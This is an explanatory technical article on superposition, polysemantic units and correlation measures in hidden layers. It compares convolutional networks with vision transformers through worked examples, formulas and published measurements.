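# Superposition and Entangled Concepts in Hidden Layers: Attention-Based and Convolutional Networks Compared

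## Hidden units, concepts, convolution and attention

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training sets the weights used to compute their numbers, but nobody decides in advance what the numbers should stand for, so researchers try to work out afterwards what each one represents. This is often hard, because one number may rise for several unrelated things, or several numbers may rise together.

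Image-recognition networks come in two main families. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, using weights that stay fixed after training. Vision transformers (ViTs) combine information from anywhere in the image through an operation called attention, which computes new mixing weights for each image. Concepts in the hidden layers can be "correlated" or "entangled" in at least three different senses, and whether attention keeps them further apart than convolution does may depend on which sense is meant.

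### Layers, units and concepts

In InceptionV1, a CNN also called GoogLeNet, each hidden layer lays a grid of positions over the image and has the same set of channels at every position. A unit, or neuron, is one channel across all positions. Its activation is the number it takes at a given position for a given image. The network computes this number by multiplying activations from the previous layer by learned weights, adding the results and applying a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in one of the middle-to-late layers that detects cars. Its incoming weights raise its activation when there are wheels at the bottom of the small region it covers and car windows at the top.

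A concept (most papers say "feature") is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "wheel" or "green". There is no agreed definition. Olah and colleagues count any scalar function of the input as a feature, and call it meaningful if it responds to a property that can be put into words. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), uses a broader definition that covers any geometric structure in a layer's activations that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, including curved surfaces as well as straight lines.

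Much of the work on entanglement makes do with straight lines. Write the activations of a layer with *n* units as a vector with *n* entries. A concept direction is the vector along which the layer represents a concept. If concepts 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and have directions $W_1, W_2, \ldots$, then the layer's activation vector is

$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \cdots$$

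which is how Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, define a linear representation. Suppose a layer has three units, "wheel" has the direction (1, 0, 0) and "green" has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). A photo with wheel strength 2 and green strength 1 gives the activations (2, 0.6, 0.8). Here "wheel" has a unit to itself, while "green" is spread over two units, and one can still recover its strength by taking the dot product with its direction: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. The concepts themselves may be very complicated functions of the pixels. Only the last step, from concept strengths to activations, has to be linear.

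### Convolution and attention

Both operations compute a new vector for one position by adding up vectors from several positions. They differ in where the weights of that sum come from. For convolution,

$$y_i = \sum_{j \in L(i)} W_{i-j}\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the vector of activations at position *j*, $L(i)$ is a small neighbourhood of position *i* (often a 3×3 square) and $W_{i-j}$ is a matrix of learned weights. The subscript matters. The matrix depends only on the offset between the two positions, so a 3×3 convolution has nine matrices and applies the same nine in every corner of every image. If the car moves two positions to the right, the activations move with it. Between any one unit and another, a 5×5 convolution has a 5×5 grid of weights, and one can look at that grid as a small picture of where the earlier unit excites or inhibits the later one. There is also a cheaper variant,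 depthwise convolution, which sums each channel only with itself.

Attention works on tokens. In a language model a token is a piece of text, and in a ViT it is a patch of the image. From each token's vector the network computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying with three learned matrices. It then compares the query of one token with the keys of all tokens by dot products, and uses the results to weight the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, the formula that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave for the original transformer is

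$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in a query or key. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights for each token are positive and sum to one. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ reduces this variance to 1, which helps avoid very large scores, where the softmax has almost no gradient.

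Suppose a photo has three patches, and one patch's query gives them scores of 2, 0 and 0 after scaling. That patch's new vector then takes about 79% of its weight from the first patch and splits the rest between the other two. A different photo, with the same learned matrices, might give scores of 0, 0 and 2, which would move most of the weight to the third patch. A convolution cannot change its weights from one photo to another in this way. Transformers run several of these attention operations side by side, called heads, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight heads, with queries of length 64, in a network 512 dimensions wide.

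It is easy to overstate how much of this depends on the input. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, split a head into two parts. The attention pattern $A_{ij}$ determines how much token *i* takes from token *j*. A fixed matrix *M*, the product of the head's value and output matrices, determines what it takes and where in the receiving vector this lands. The head's contribution at position *i* is therefore

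$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, M x_j$$

Compare this with the formula for convolution. A convolution has a different matrix for each offset, and none of them changes with the image. A head has one matrix for all offsets, and scales it by a number that does change with the image. So the mixing between *positions* depends on the input, but the mixing of units with one another, which is where concepts would get tangled up within a vector, goes through fixed matrices in both cases. (With several heads the blend of their matrices shifts from image to image, but each matrix stays as it is.)

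Dai, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *CoAtNet*, list two differences between convolution and attention besides input-dependence. Attention reaches across the whole image, and its computation grows with the square of the number of positions, while convolution reaches only its neighbourhood. Convolution also treats all positions alike, while a standard ViT does not, because it adds a position-specific vector to each patch. Replacing convolution with attention in the usual way therefore changes all three properties at once.

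### Where each operation sits in a network

The standard modern CNN is the ResNet, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, built from blocks that compute $y = F(x) + x$: the block works out a correction and adds it to its own input. In the simpler version of the block the steps run in this order:

convolution (3×3) → batch norm → ReLU → convolution (3×3) → batch norm → add the block's input → ReLU

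Batch norm rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread. Deeper ResNets use a "bottleneck" block with three convolutions. In the first stage of the 50-layer network, a 1×1 convolution reduces 256 channels to 64, a 3×3 convolution processes those 64, and another 1×1 convolution expands them back to 256. The block then adds its input to the result channel by channel and applies the last ReLU to the sum.

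A ViT starts by cutting the image into patches. With patches of 16×16 pixels, a 224×224 image gives 196 of them, and the network maps each one to a vector, which in the ViT-Base model has 768 entries. It also adds one extra token, whose final state serves to classify the image. The block that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, took over from language models is

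layer norm → attention → add the input → layer norm → MLP → add the input

Layer norm rescales each token's vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of hidden units, applies a smooth variant of the ReLU to each, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. In ViT-Base, the widths go from 768 to 3,072 and back to 768.

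In a transformer, each attention and MLP layer adds its output to the token's vector, so at any depth that vector is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues named this running vector the residual stream. A ResNet has something similar, but applies a ReLU after every addition. A transformer applies no nonlinearity to the stream's individual coordinates, so the stream's axes are not special (it has no "privileged basis"), and there is little reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

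This is why the "neurons" of a transformer are nearly always the hidden units of its MLPs. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a language model, defines the word this way, with the activation read after the nonlinearity. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). ViT-Base has 36,864 of these neurons across its 12 blocks, and the MLPs hold about two thirds of the weights in each block.

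Vaswani and colleagues note that a transformer's MLP, which is separate from its attention layers, can be described as two convolutions with a window of size 1. A study that compares the MLP neurons of a ViT with the channels of a ResNet is therefore comparing two kinds of convolutional unit, one of which receives its input through attention. Attention may well affect what those neurons come to respond to, but the comparison doesn't measure attention directly.

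There are still reasons to expect attention to help. A ViT can use the patches relevant to a concept and give the rest almost no weight, and different heads can perform different tasks. Vaswani and colleagues found that individual heads in their translation model specialised, and suggested that self-attention might make models more interpretable.

### What "correlated concepts" can mean

Someone who says that a network's concepts are correlated may mean that its *units* rise and fall together. This is unit correlation, and the usual measure is the Pearson correlation. For two units with activations $a_k$ and $b_k$ on inputs $k = 1, 2, \ldots$ and means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$,

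$$r = \frac{\sum_k (a_k - \bar a)(b_k - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (a_k - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (b_k - \bar b)^2}}$$

It runs from −1 to 1, and one can compute it without any idea of what either unit represents.

Entanglement can also mean that single units respond to several unrelated concepts. Such units are called polysemantic, while those that respond to one concept are monosemantic. The best-known polysemantic unit is one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues argue that it isn't detecting a subtle trait that cats and cars share, because images optimised to activate it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. Another unit in the same network responds to dog heads facing either left or right, which on any sensible reading are one concept.

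It is not always clear whether a neuron is polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show a neuron in a language model that adds the name "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when the question is who wrote one of the Gospels. The neuron looks polysemantic because it responds to unrelated subjects, even though it makes the same contribution to the output in both cases.

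A third meaning is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts' directions cannot all be at right angles, so reading off one concept picks up a little of the others. Superposition is a property of the layer's whole activation space, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues note that it can occur where no individual unit is meaningful, as in a residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream of a typical transformer but not in the MLPs.

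Superposition is also the leading explanation for polysemantic units, which is probably why people often use the two words interchangeably. If a layer has more concepts than units, and every concept activates at least one unit, then some unit must respond to more than one concept. The explanation is disputed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now rejects it even for the InceptionV1 example that he and Olah used to introduce the term.

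The reverse inference fails. For example, a layer might have two units and represent two concepts with strengths *p* and *q*, where one unit's activation is *p* + *q* and the other's is *p* − *q*. Both units are polysemantic, but there is no superposition, because the two concepts lie at right angles in a two-dimensional space. If *p* and *q* are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between the units is zero, so measuring only correlation would not reveal that they are polysemantic.

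The opposite can also happen, because concepts co-occur in the data. Photos of cars tend to show wheels, and photos of dogs show fur. Olah and colleagues mention a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector as two features that could be highly correlated and still be importantly different. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 photos show a car, that 90 of those also show wheels, and that another 20 photos show wheels without a car. Suppose also that a network has one unit that outputs 1 for every photo with a car and 0 for all others, and a second unit that does the same for wheels. Neither unit is polysemantic, and two concepts in two dimensions need no superposition, yet the correlation between the units is about 0.84. Any pair of units that detected cars and wheels without error on these photos would have the same correlation, whether in a CNN or a ViT.

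## Measuring correlation between hidden units

Correlation between hidden units is the easiest kind of entanglement to measure, because it requires no list of concepts and takes only a few lines of code to calculate. It is harder to decide which layer and images to use and what counts as one observation, and different choices can produce quite different results for the same network.

### From activations to a single number

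The first step is to choose which layer's activations to measure. *Dissecting Representation Structure in Vision Transformers* (Nguyen and Cheung, 2026) distinguishes 18 places to read them in a ViT, including the queries, keys and values, the output of attention, the MLP's hidden units before and after their nonlinearity, and the residual stream before and after layer norm. Nguyen and Cheung wanted to predict a ViT's accuracy without training it, and one of their predictors was the entropy of the untrained network's activations, a measure of how spread out the values are. Across 1,000 networks, the rank correlation between this predictor and accuracy was 0.84 when they read the MLP's hidden units before the nonlinearity, but 0.14 when they read the same units just after it.

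One then runs images through the network and records the activations in a table with a column for each unit and a row for each observation. Each row can be one position in an image for a CNN, or one token for a ViT. To get one row per image instead, one can average each unit over the whole image or, in a ViT, keep only the extra classification token.

A published "correlation matrix" can have either units or tokens as its variables, so its axes are worth checking. Nguyen and Cheung compute both versions. Correlation between tokens means that different patches of an image have similar vectors, which doesn't show whether two units rise and fall together.

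For unit correlation, subtract each column's mean, divide by its standard deviation, and call the resulting table *Z*. With *N* rows, the correlation matrix is

$$R = \frac{1}{N} Z^T Z$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ is the Pearson correlation between units *i* and *j*, and the diagonal entries are all 1. A layer of 768 units has 294,528 different pairs, so one needs a summary. The simplest is the mean absolute off-diagonal correlation:

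$$\overline{|r|} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} |R_{ij}|$$

Without the absolute values, positive and negative correlations would cancel. Zollikofer, Egressy and colleagues (2024) use the same quantity in *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* and call it "average absolute covariance".

The participation ratio summarises the matrix differently, by estimating how many directions the activations use. It starts from the covariance matrix *C*, which one computes like *R* but without dividing by the standard deviations. The eigenvalues of *C*, $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_n$, are the variances of the activations along *n* perpendicular axes, chosen so that the axes are uncorrelated with one another. Then

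$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{\text{Tr}(C)^2}{\text{Tr}(C^2)}$$

This equals *n* if the variance is the same in every direction, and 1 if all the activations lie on a line. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) interprets values in between as a count of equally active dimensions. The second form, which appears in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025), uses the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries), which avoids computing eigenvalues.

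The two summaries are more closely related than they look. If one applies the participation ratio to *R* instead of *C*, the trace of *R* is *n*, the trace of $R^2$ is the sum of all the squared correlations, and the formula becomes

$$\text{PR} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\overline{r^2}}$$

where $\overline{r^2}$ is the mean squared off-diagonal correlation. Weak correlations add up quickly. If every pair among 768 units has a correlation of 0.1 or −0.1, which most people would call negligible, the participation ratio is only about 89.

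Both summaries can still miss redundancy that involves many units at once. Zollikofer and colleagues construct a case in which all but one of the units are independent, and the last is a scaled sum of the others. With 100 independent units of variance 1 and a 101st equal to their sum divided by 10, any 100 units determine the remaining one exactly. Yet the mean absolute correlation is 0.002, and the participation ratio is 99 out of a possible 101. The smallest eigenvalue reveals the redundancy because it is exactly 0. So does what Zollikofer and colleagues call linear redundancy, the share of each unit's variance that a regression on all the others predicts, which is 100% here.

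### Uncorrelated units can be mixed, and clean units correlated

In the earlier example, a layer's two units carry the sum and the difference of two independent concepts, *a* and *b*. If both concepts have variance 1 and the activations are $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, the units are uncorrelated and also have variance 1. Both eigenvalues are then 1 and the participation ratio is 2, the best possible score for two units, even though each unit mixes the two concepts equally.

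Now let each unit carry one concept, but let the concepts have a correlation of 0.8 in the data, much like the cars and wheels earlier. The correlation matrix is

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, and the participation ratio is $4/(3.24 + 0.04) \approx 1.22$. The clean layer looks worse than the mixed one by either summary.

Mixing these correlated concepts would improve the score. The units $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ would have variances of 1.8 and 0.2 and a correlation of 0. A network can only remove this kind of correlation by mixing the concepts or distorting them. Barlow Twins, a training method that Zollikofer and colleagues build on, penalises correlations between a network's output units. This penalty may make those units less clean when the concepts in the training images tend to co-occur.

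Low correlation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for clean units. It also does not determine whether the layer is in superposition, because that depends on the angles between concept directions.

### Rotations and privileged bases

The clean and mixed layers in these examples differ only by a 45-degree turn of the axes, with one axis flipped. Multiplying every activation vector by a rotation matrix *U* changes the covariance matrix from *C* to $U C U^T$. The eigenvalues don't change, so the participation ratio stays the same, but the correlations between individual units can change a great deal. For example, if two uncorrelated units have variances 9 and 1, then after the 45-degree turn both have variance 5 and their covariance is 4, so their correlation is 0.8. The participation ratio is 100/82, or 1.22, before and after.

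That invariance holds only for the covariance matrix. Standardising the units first makes the result depend on the axes, and in this example the participation ratio of the *correlation* matrix falls from 2 to 1.22.

Whether a rotation matters depends on the layer. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares layers to computer memory. Processors have operations that act on bytes, so programs tend to store one thing per byte. Similarly, a nonlinearity acts on units one at a time, which makes it useful for a concept to line up with a unit and gives the layer a privileged basis.

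In a ResNet, a ReLU acts on the channels inside each block and again after each addition, so the individual channels are special in nearly every layer one would want to read. ConvNeXt, a more recent CNN, applies no nonlinearity after the addition, but its channels are still special because each block begins with a depthwise convolution, which has a separate spatial filter for each channel. Rotating the channels would change what those filters compute.

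In a ViT the hidden units of the MLPs have a privileged basis. The queries and keys within a head do not, because rotating both by the same matrix leaves every dot product between them unchanged:

$$(QU)(KU)^T = Q\,U U^T K^T = QK^T$$

One can likewise rotate a head's values and undo the rotation in the output matrix. The same is true of the residual stream, if one ignores a small dependence on the axes in layer norm. Every layer reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another, and adjusting these matrices can cancel any rotation.

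In practice, the coordinates of the residual stream still behave differently from other directions. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a language model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extremely large values. The researchers also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are common. If each concept had a random direction, the entries of an activation vector should have a kurtosis of about 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and randomly rotating the activations brought it down to almost exactly 3.

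Elhage and colleagues then removed the axis-dependence from layer norm, and the extreme values remained. Rotating every matrix in the modified model barely changed its loss, so the trained network does not depend on those particular axes. They mainly suspected Adam, a common training algorithm that scales each weight's update separately. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent removed the effect in a language model with 12 million parameters. Researchers usually train ViTs with Adam or a similar algorithm, so ViTs probably have some special coordinates too.

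A few high-variance units can sharply lower the participation ratio of the covariance matrix. If 768 units are independent but one has 20 times the standard deviation of the others, the ratio falls from 768 to about 8.5. It makes sense to report the ratio with and without the few highest-variance units. For pairwise correlations, the better comparison is between CNN channels and ViT MLP hidden units, both read after the nonlinearity.

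### Chance, positions, dead units and width

With *N* independent observations, the measured correlation between two unrelated units has an expected absolute value of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi N)}$, or 0.025 for 1,000 observations. Averaging over many pairs doesn't reduce this, because absolute values cannot cancel, so a mean absolute correlation of 0.03 from 1,000 images is mostly noise. The measured participation ratio is also too low. For *n* independent units of equal variance, it is about $nN/(n+N)$ instead of *n*. With 1,000 observations, this gives 434 for a layer of 768 units and 672 for a layer of 2,048 units. The underestimate is therefore proportionally larger for wide layers than for narrow ones, unless there are many more observations than units.

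Using every position as a row turns 1,000 images with 196 patches each into 196,000 rows, but these rows are not independent observations because neighbouring patches look alike. A safer way to find the chance level of correlation is to shuffle the order of the images separately for each unit, keeping the positions within each image together, and compute the correlations again.

Pooling over positions can also greatly change the measured correlation. Suppose that half of the images show a car and the layer has four positions. In every image with a car, a wheel unit outputs 1 at one position and a window unit outputs 1 at a different one, and both output 0 everywhere else. Across positions, the units have a correlation of −0.14 because they are never active in the same place. Averaging each unit over the image first gives a correlation of 1 because the units are active in the same images.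 Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and a study that measures a CNN at every position and a ViT only at its classification token would be comparing one with the other.

Dead units output the same value for every input. Their variance is 0, so their correlations are undefined, but some analyses record them as 0 without reporting it. If half of a layer's 768 units were dead and the live ones had a mean absolute correlation of 0.10, recording the undefined correlations as 0 would lower the layer's score to 0.025. Units that are almost dead can raise the score instead, because two units that are active only on the same single image can have a correlation of 1. An analysis should leave out both kinds of unit and report how many there were.

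Differences in width are the problem that most affects comparisons between CNNs and ViTs, because the usual models differ in width. Dividing the participation ratio by the number of units does not correct for this. Suppose two layers have the same root-mean-square correlation of 0.15. The formula above gives a participation ratio of 42 for 768 units and 44 for 2,048 units. Dividing by width turns these into 5.5% and 2.1%, so the narrower layer seems to use its units much better, although the correlations are equally strong.

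Comparing layers of the same width avoids the problem, and suitable networks exist. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced ConvNeXt, includes versions with a constant width of 384, 768 or 1,024, the same as the small, base and large ViTs. Each is within 0.2 percentage points of the corresponding ViT in accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. (Matching their training is a further problem.)

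### Comparing whole layers with CKA

Much of what people know about the difference between ViT and CNN representations comes from centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar two layers are. The layers can have different widths and belong to different networks. One runs the same *m* images through both and takes, for each layer, the dot product between the activation vectors of every pair of images. This gives two *m*×*m* tables. After centring the rows and columns of each to obtain $K'$ and $L'$, one computes

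$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K'_{ij} L'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K'^2_{ij}}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L'^2_{ij}}}$$

The result is 1 if the two layers agree perfectly about which images are alike, and near 0 if they have nothing in common.

Rotating a layer, reordering its units or scaling them all by the same factor changes the dot products by at most a constant factor, so CKA stays the same. This is convenient for comparing networks, but it means that CKA cannot detect mixed units. For example, a layer with one unit for *a* and one for *b* has a CKA of exactly 1 with a layer whose units are $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$.

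In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) applied CKA to some of the first ViTs and to ResNets, most of them trained on a Google collection of 300 million images. Early and late layers were much alike in a ViT but less similar in a ResNet, whose layers fell into distinct stages. The lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT's, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The last third of the ViT's layers were unlike any in the ResNet.

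Attention seems to explain some of this. Raghu and colleagues compared groups of heads from the first block of a ViT with the lower ResNet layers. Heads that attended to nearby patches were the most similar to those layers, and the similarity fell steadily as heads attended to more distant patches. But the uniformity within the ViT depended heavily on its skip connections, which add each block's input to its output. When they trained ViTs without the skip connections in one block, the layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it. ResNets also have skip connections, but in a ViT the carried-forward input is larger relative to what each block adds.

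*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) found a similar contrast with a more modern CNN, ConvNeXt. Neighbouring ConvNeXt layers differed widely in how well they predicted one another, while in the other models the differences grew smoothly with the distance between layers. These results describe how representations change with depth, but they aren't evidence about whether a ViT's units are less correlated with one another than a CNN's.

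### Measured values in CNNs and ViTs

No published study appears to report the mean absolute correlation between hidden units for both a trained CNN and a trained ViT. Zollikofer and colleagues measured it for the 512 units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18, under several training methods, but they showed the values only in plots and did not include a ViT.

Many papers estimate a layer's "intrinsic dimension", which is different from its participation ratio. A curve that winds through a layer's activation space has an intrinsic dimension of 1, however many directions it passes through. Researchers usually estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between each activation vector and its nearest neighbours. In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues describe how these estimates typically rise in the early layers of CNNs and then fall, and they found a similar pattern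 along the visual cortex of rats.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the rise in intrinsic dimension in the networks cannot be real. Nearly all networks consist of layers that stretch distances by no more than some fixed factor, and they prove that such layers can never increase the intrinsic dimension. They also found that the estimates in CNNs, ViTs and language models closely follow the entropy of the eigenvalues, which is high when the variance is spread over many directions. The older estimates may well reflect something like the participation ratio, but measuring that directly is better.

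*ConvNeXt V2* (Woo, Debnath and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a direct comparison of channels. For every layer of several ConvNeXts and a ViT, Woo and colleagues treated each channel's values across an image as a vector and averaged the cosine distance over all pairs of channels, using 1,000 ImageNet images. In a ConvNeXt trained to reconstruct images with 60% of their area hidden, many channels were dead, saturated or copies of one another. A ConvNeXt trained on labels lost channel diversity only in its last layers, so the training task made a large difference within one architecture. The paper plots the comparison with the ViT but gives no numbers for it.

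Cosine similarity differs from correlation because it does not subtract each channel's mean. If two independent units have normally distributed inputs with mean 0 and each applies a ReLU, their correlation is 0 but the cosine between them is about 0.32. Differences in how often units are active can therefore be mistaken for differences in redundancy.

Majhi (2026) reports measured participation ratios in *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, and uses them to explain why a test for overlap between classes loses power in wide layers. The images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The last column of the table gives the root-mean-square correlation that each layer would have if all its units had equal variance, calculated with the formula from earlier in this section.

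| Layer | Units | Participation ratio | Share of width | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, stage 1 | 256 | 6 | 2.3% | 0.40 |
| ResNet-50, stage 2 | 512 | 13 | 2.5% | 0.27 |
| ResNet-50, stage 3 | 1,024 | 33 | 3.2% | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50, stage 4 | 2,048 | 43 | 2.1% | 0.15 |
| ViT-Base, block 3 | 768 | 9 | 1.2% | 0.33 |
| ViT-Base, block 6 | 768 | 27 | 3.5% | 0.19 |
| ViT-Base, block 9 | 768 | 95 | 12.4% | 0.10 |
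| ViT-Base, block 12 | 768 | 46 | 6.0% | 0.14 |
| ViT-Base, final | 768 | 56 | 7.3% | 0.13 |

At the end of the network, the ViT uses more than three times as large a share of its width as the ResNet. Most of that gap comes from dividing by width, since the implied correlations are close, at 0.13 for the ViT and 0.15 for the ResNet. The networks differ more about three quarters of the way through, where the participation ratio is 95 for the ViT and 33 for the ResNet. The implied correlations are only a rough guide because they assume that all units have equal variance, which is surely not true. In the ViT's residual stream, the correlations between individual coordinates would also depend on the choice of axes.

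Majhi also measured a larger ViT, which had a participation ratio of 26 after its last block and 81 at the final measurement point. The only standard step between those two points is a layer norm. Measuring a layer before or after one normalisation can apparently change the participation ratio more than switching between a ResNet and a ViT. Schulte and Rügamer saw the same effect in language models, and left the last layer out of most of their plots because its layer norm changed the activations drastically.

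Majhi's measurements make it hard to attribute differences in participation ratio to attention itself. BERT and GPT-2 are both transformers with a width of 768, but BERT's participation ratios range from 20 to 34 and GPT-2's from 1 to 6. A few coordinates with very large values could explain GPT-2's low ratios.

*Measuring Memory and Generalization as Separable Geometric Channels* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for ViTs. The 30 directions with the most variance accounted for 69–80% of the total in its ViT features and 97–99% in its ResNet features. A mismatch between layers can easily mislead, however. In another of the study's tests, the ViT seemed to respond weakly when measured on features from the fourth block, but not when measured on the final classification token. The study also found that training on correct labels removed nearly all the variation within each class. If there are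 few classes, that alone would concentrate the variance in a few directions in any architecture.

The last stage of Majhi's ResNet-50 has a participation ratio of 43, so its top 30 directions can explain at most about 84% of the variance. That limit is closer to the 69–80% reported for ViTs than to the 97–99% reported for ResNets, so the ResNet figure does not apply to this model.

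## Measuring overlap between concept directions

To detect superposition, researchers need to examine the concept directions, but in a trained network they don't know these in advance. Most of what they have learned about superposition therefore comes from toy models, where they choose the concepts and can read each direction from the weights.

### A toy model with known concepts

For *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of *n* concept strengths into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then recover the list. Each strength $x_i$ is 0 with probability *S* and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. *S* is the sparsity: when it is 0.95, each concept is present in 5% of inputs. The network compresses the list with a matrix *W*, then reconstructs it with the transpose of the same matrix, a bias for each concept and a ReLU:

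$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

Column *i* of *W*, written $W_i$, is the direction of concept *i*. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each concept:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The matrix $W^T W$ has one row and one column for each concept. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths $\|W_i\|^2$, which are about 1 for concepts that the network represents and 0 for those it does not represent. The off-diagonal entry $W_i \cdot W_j$ is the interference, the amount that concept *j* adds to the reconstruction of concept *i*. If "wheel" and "green" have directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.3 between them, a green photo without wheels gets a wheel reading of 0.3 before the bias and the ReLU.

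Storing more concepts than there are dimensions can help only if the network has the ReLU, and even then it depends on how sparse the concepts are. The simplest case has two equally important concepts and one dimension. The network can use the dimension for one concept and ignore the other, or it can represent them in opposite directions, with *W* = (1, −1). In the second arrangement, errors arise only when both concepts are present. When one appears alone, its interference with the other is negative and the ReLU replaces it with zero, so the network recovers the concept perfectly.

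Let *p* = 1 − *S* be the probability that a concept is present. Storing two concepts in opposite directions along one dimension, with zero bias, has an expected loss of $p^2/3$. Ignoring one concept and always guessing its mean has an expected loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$. If both concepts are always present, the losses are 0.33 and 0.08, so ignoring one is better. If each is present 5% of the time, the losses are 0.0008 and 0.016, so ignoring one has about 19 times the loss of sharing the dimension. Sharing is better at small *p* because its loss shrinks with $p^2$, while the loss from ignoring a concept shrinks roughly in proportion to *p*.

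Larger models behaved similarly. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five dimensions to represent 20 concepts of decreasing importance. When the inputs were dense, the network stored the five most important concepts at right angles and dropped the rest. As the inputs became sparser, it also stored less important concepts, in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and eventually every concept shared its dimensions with others.

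### How much of a dimension each concept gets

To measure this sharing for a single concept, Elhage and colleagues defined its feature dimensionality,

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{(\hat W_i \cdot W_1)^2 + (\hat W_i \cdot W_2)^2 + \cdots + (\hat W_i \cdot W_n)^2}$$

with $\hat W_i$ standing for $W_i$ rescaled to length 1. The sum runs over all *n* concepts, including concept *i* itself. The numerator measures how strongly the layer represents the concept, and the denominator adds up everything that lies along its direction. A concept with a dimension to itself has a dimensionality of 1. In an opposite (or "antipodal") pair, each concept gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

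Five equally important concepts in two dimensions can form a regular pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. Each direction has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the two directions further away. For vectors of length 1, this gives

$$D_i = \frac{1}{1 + 2(0.31)^2 + 2(0.81)^2} \approx \frac{1}{1 + 0.19 + 1.31} = \frac{2}{5}$$

The five dimensionalities add up to 2, the number of dimensions available. If one concept is present at strength 1, the five readings before the bias and ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. A small negative bias reduces the two readings of 0.31, and the trained network's vectors are slightly longer to compensate.

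In models with 400 concepts and 30 dimensions, the dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions that match regular shapes, including 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle and 3/8 for a square antiprism. Elhage and colleagues thought this neat geometry might well be partly specific to the toy model. Real concepts differ more in importance and frequency than these did.

### Concepts that occur together and concepts that don't

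Real concepts are also correlated. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two hidden dimensions on pairs of concepts that always appeared together. With two pairs, the networks placed the members of each pair at right angles. With three pairs, they placed the members of each pair side by side, or merged them into a single direction if the concepts were present often enough. The networks gave opposite directions to concepts that never appeared together.

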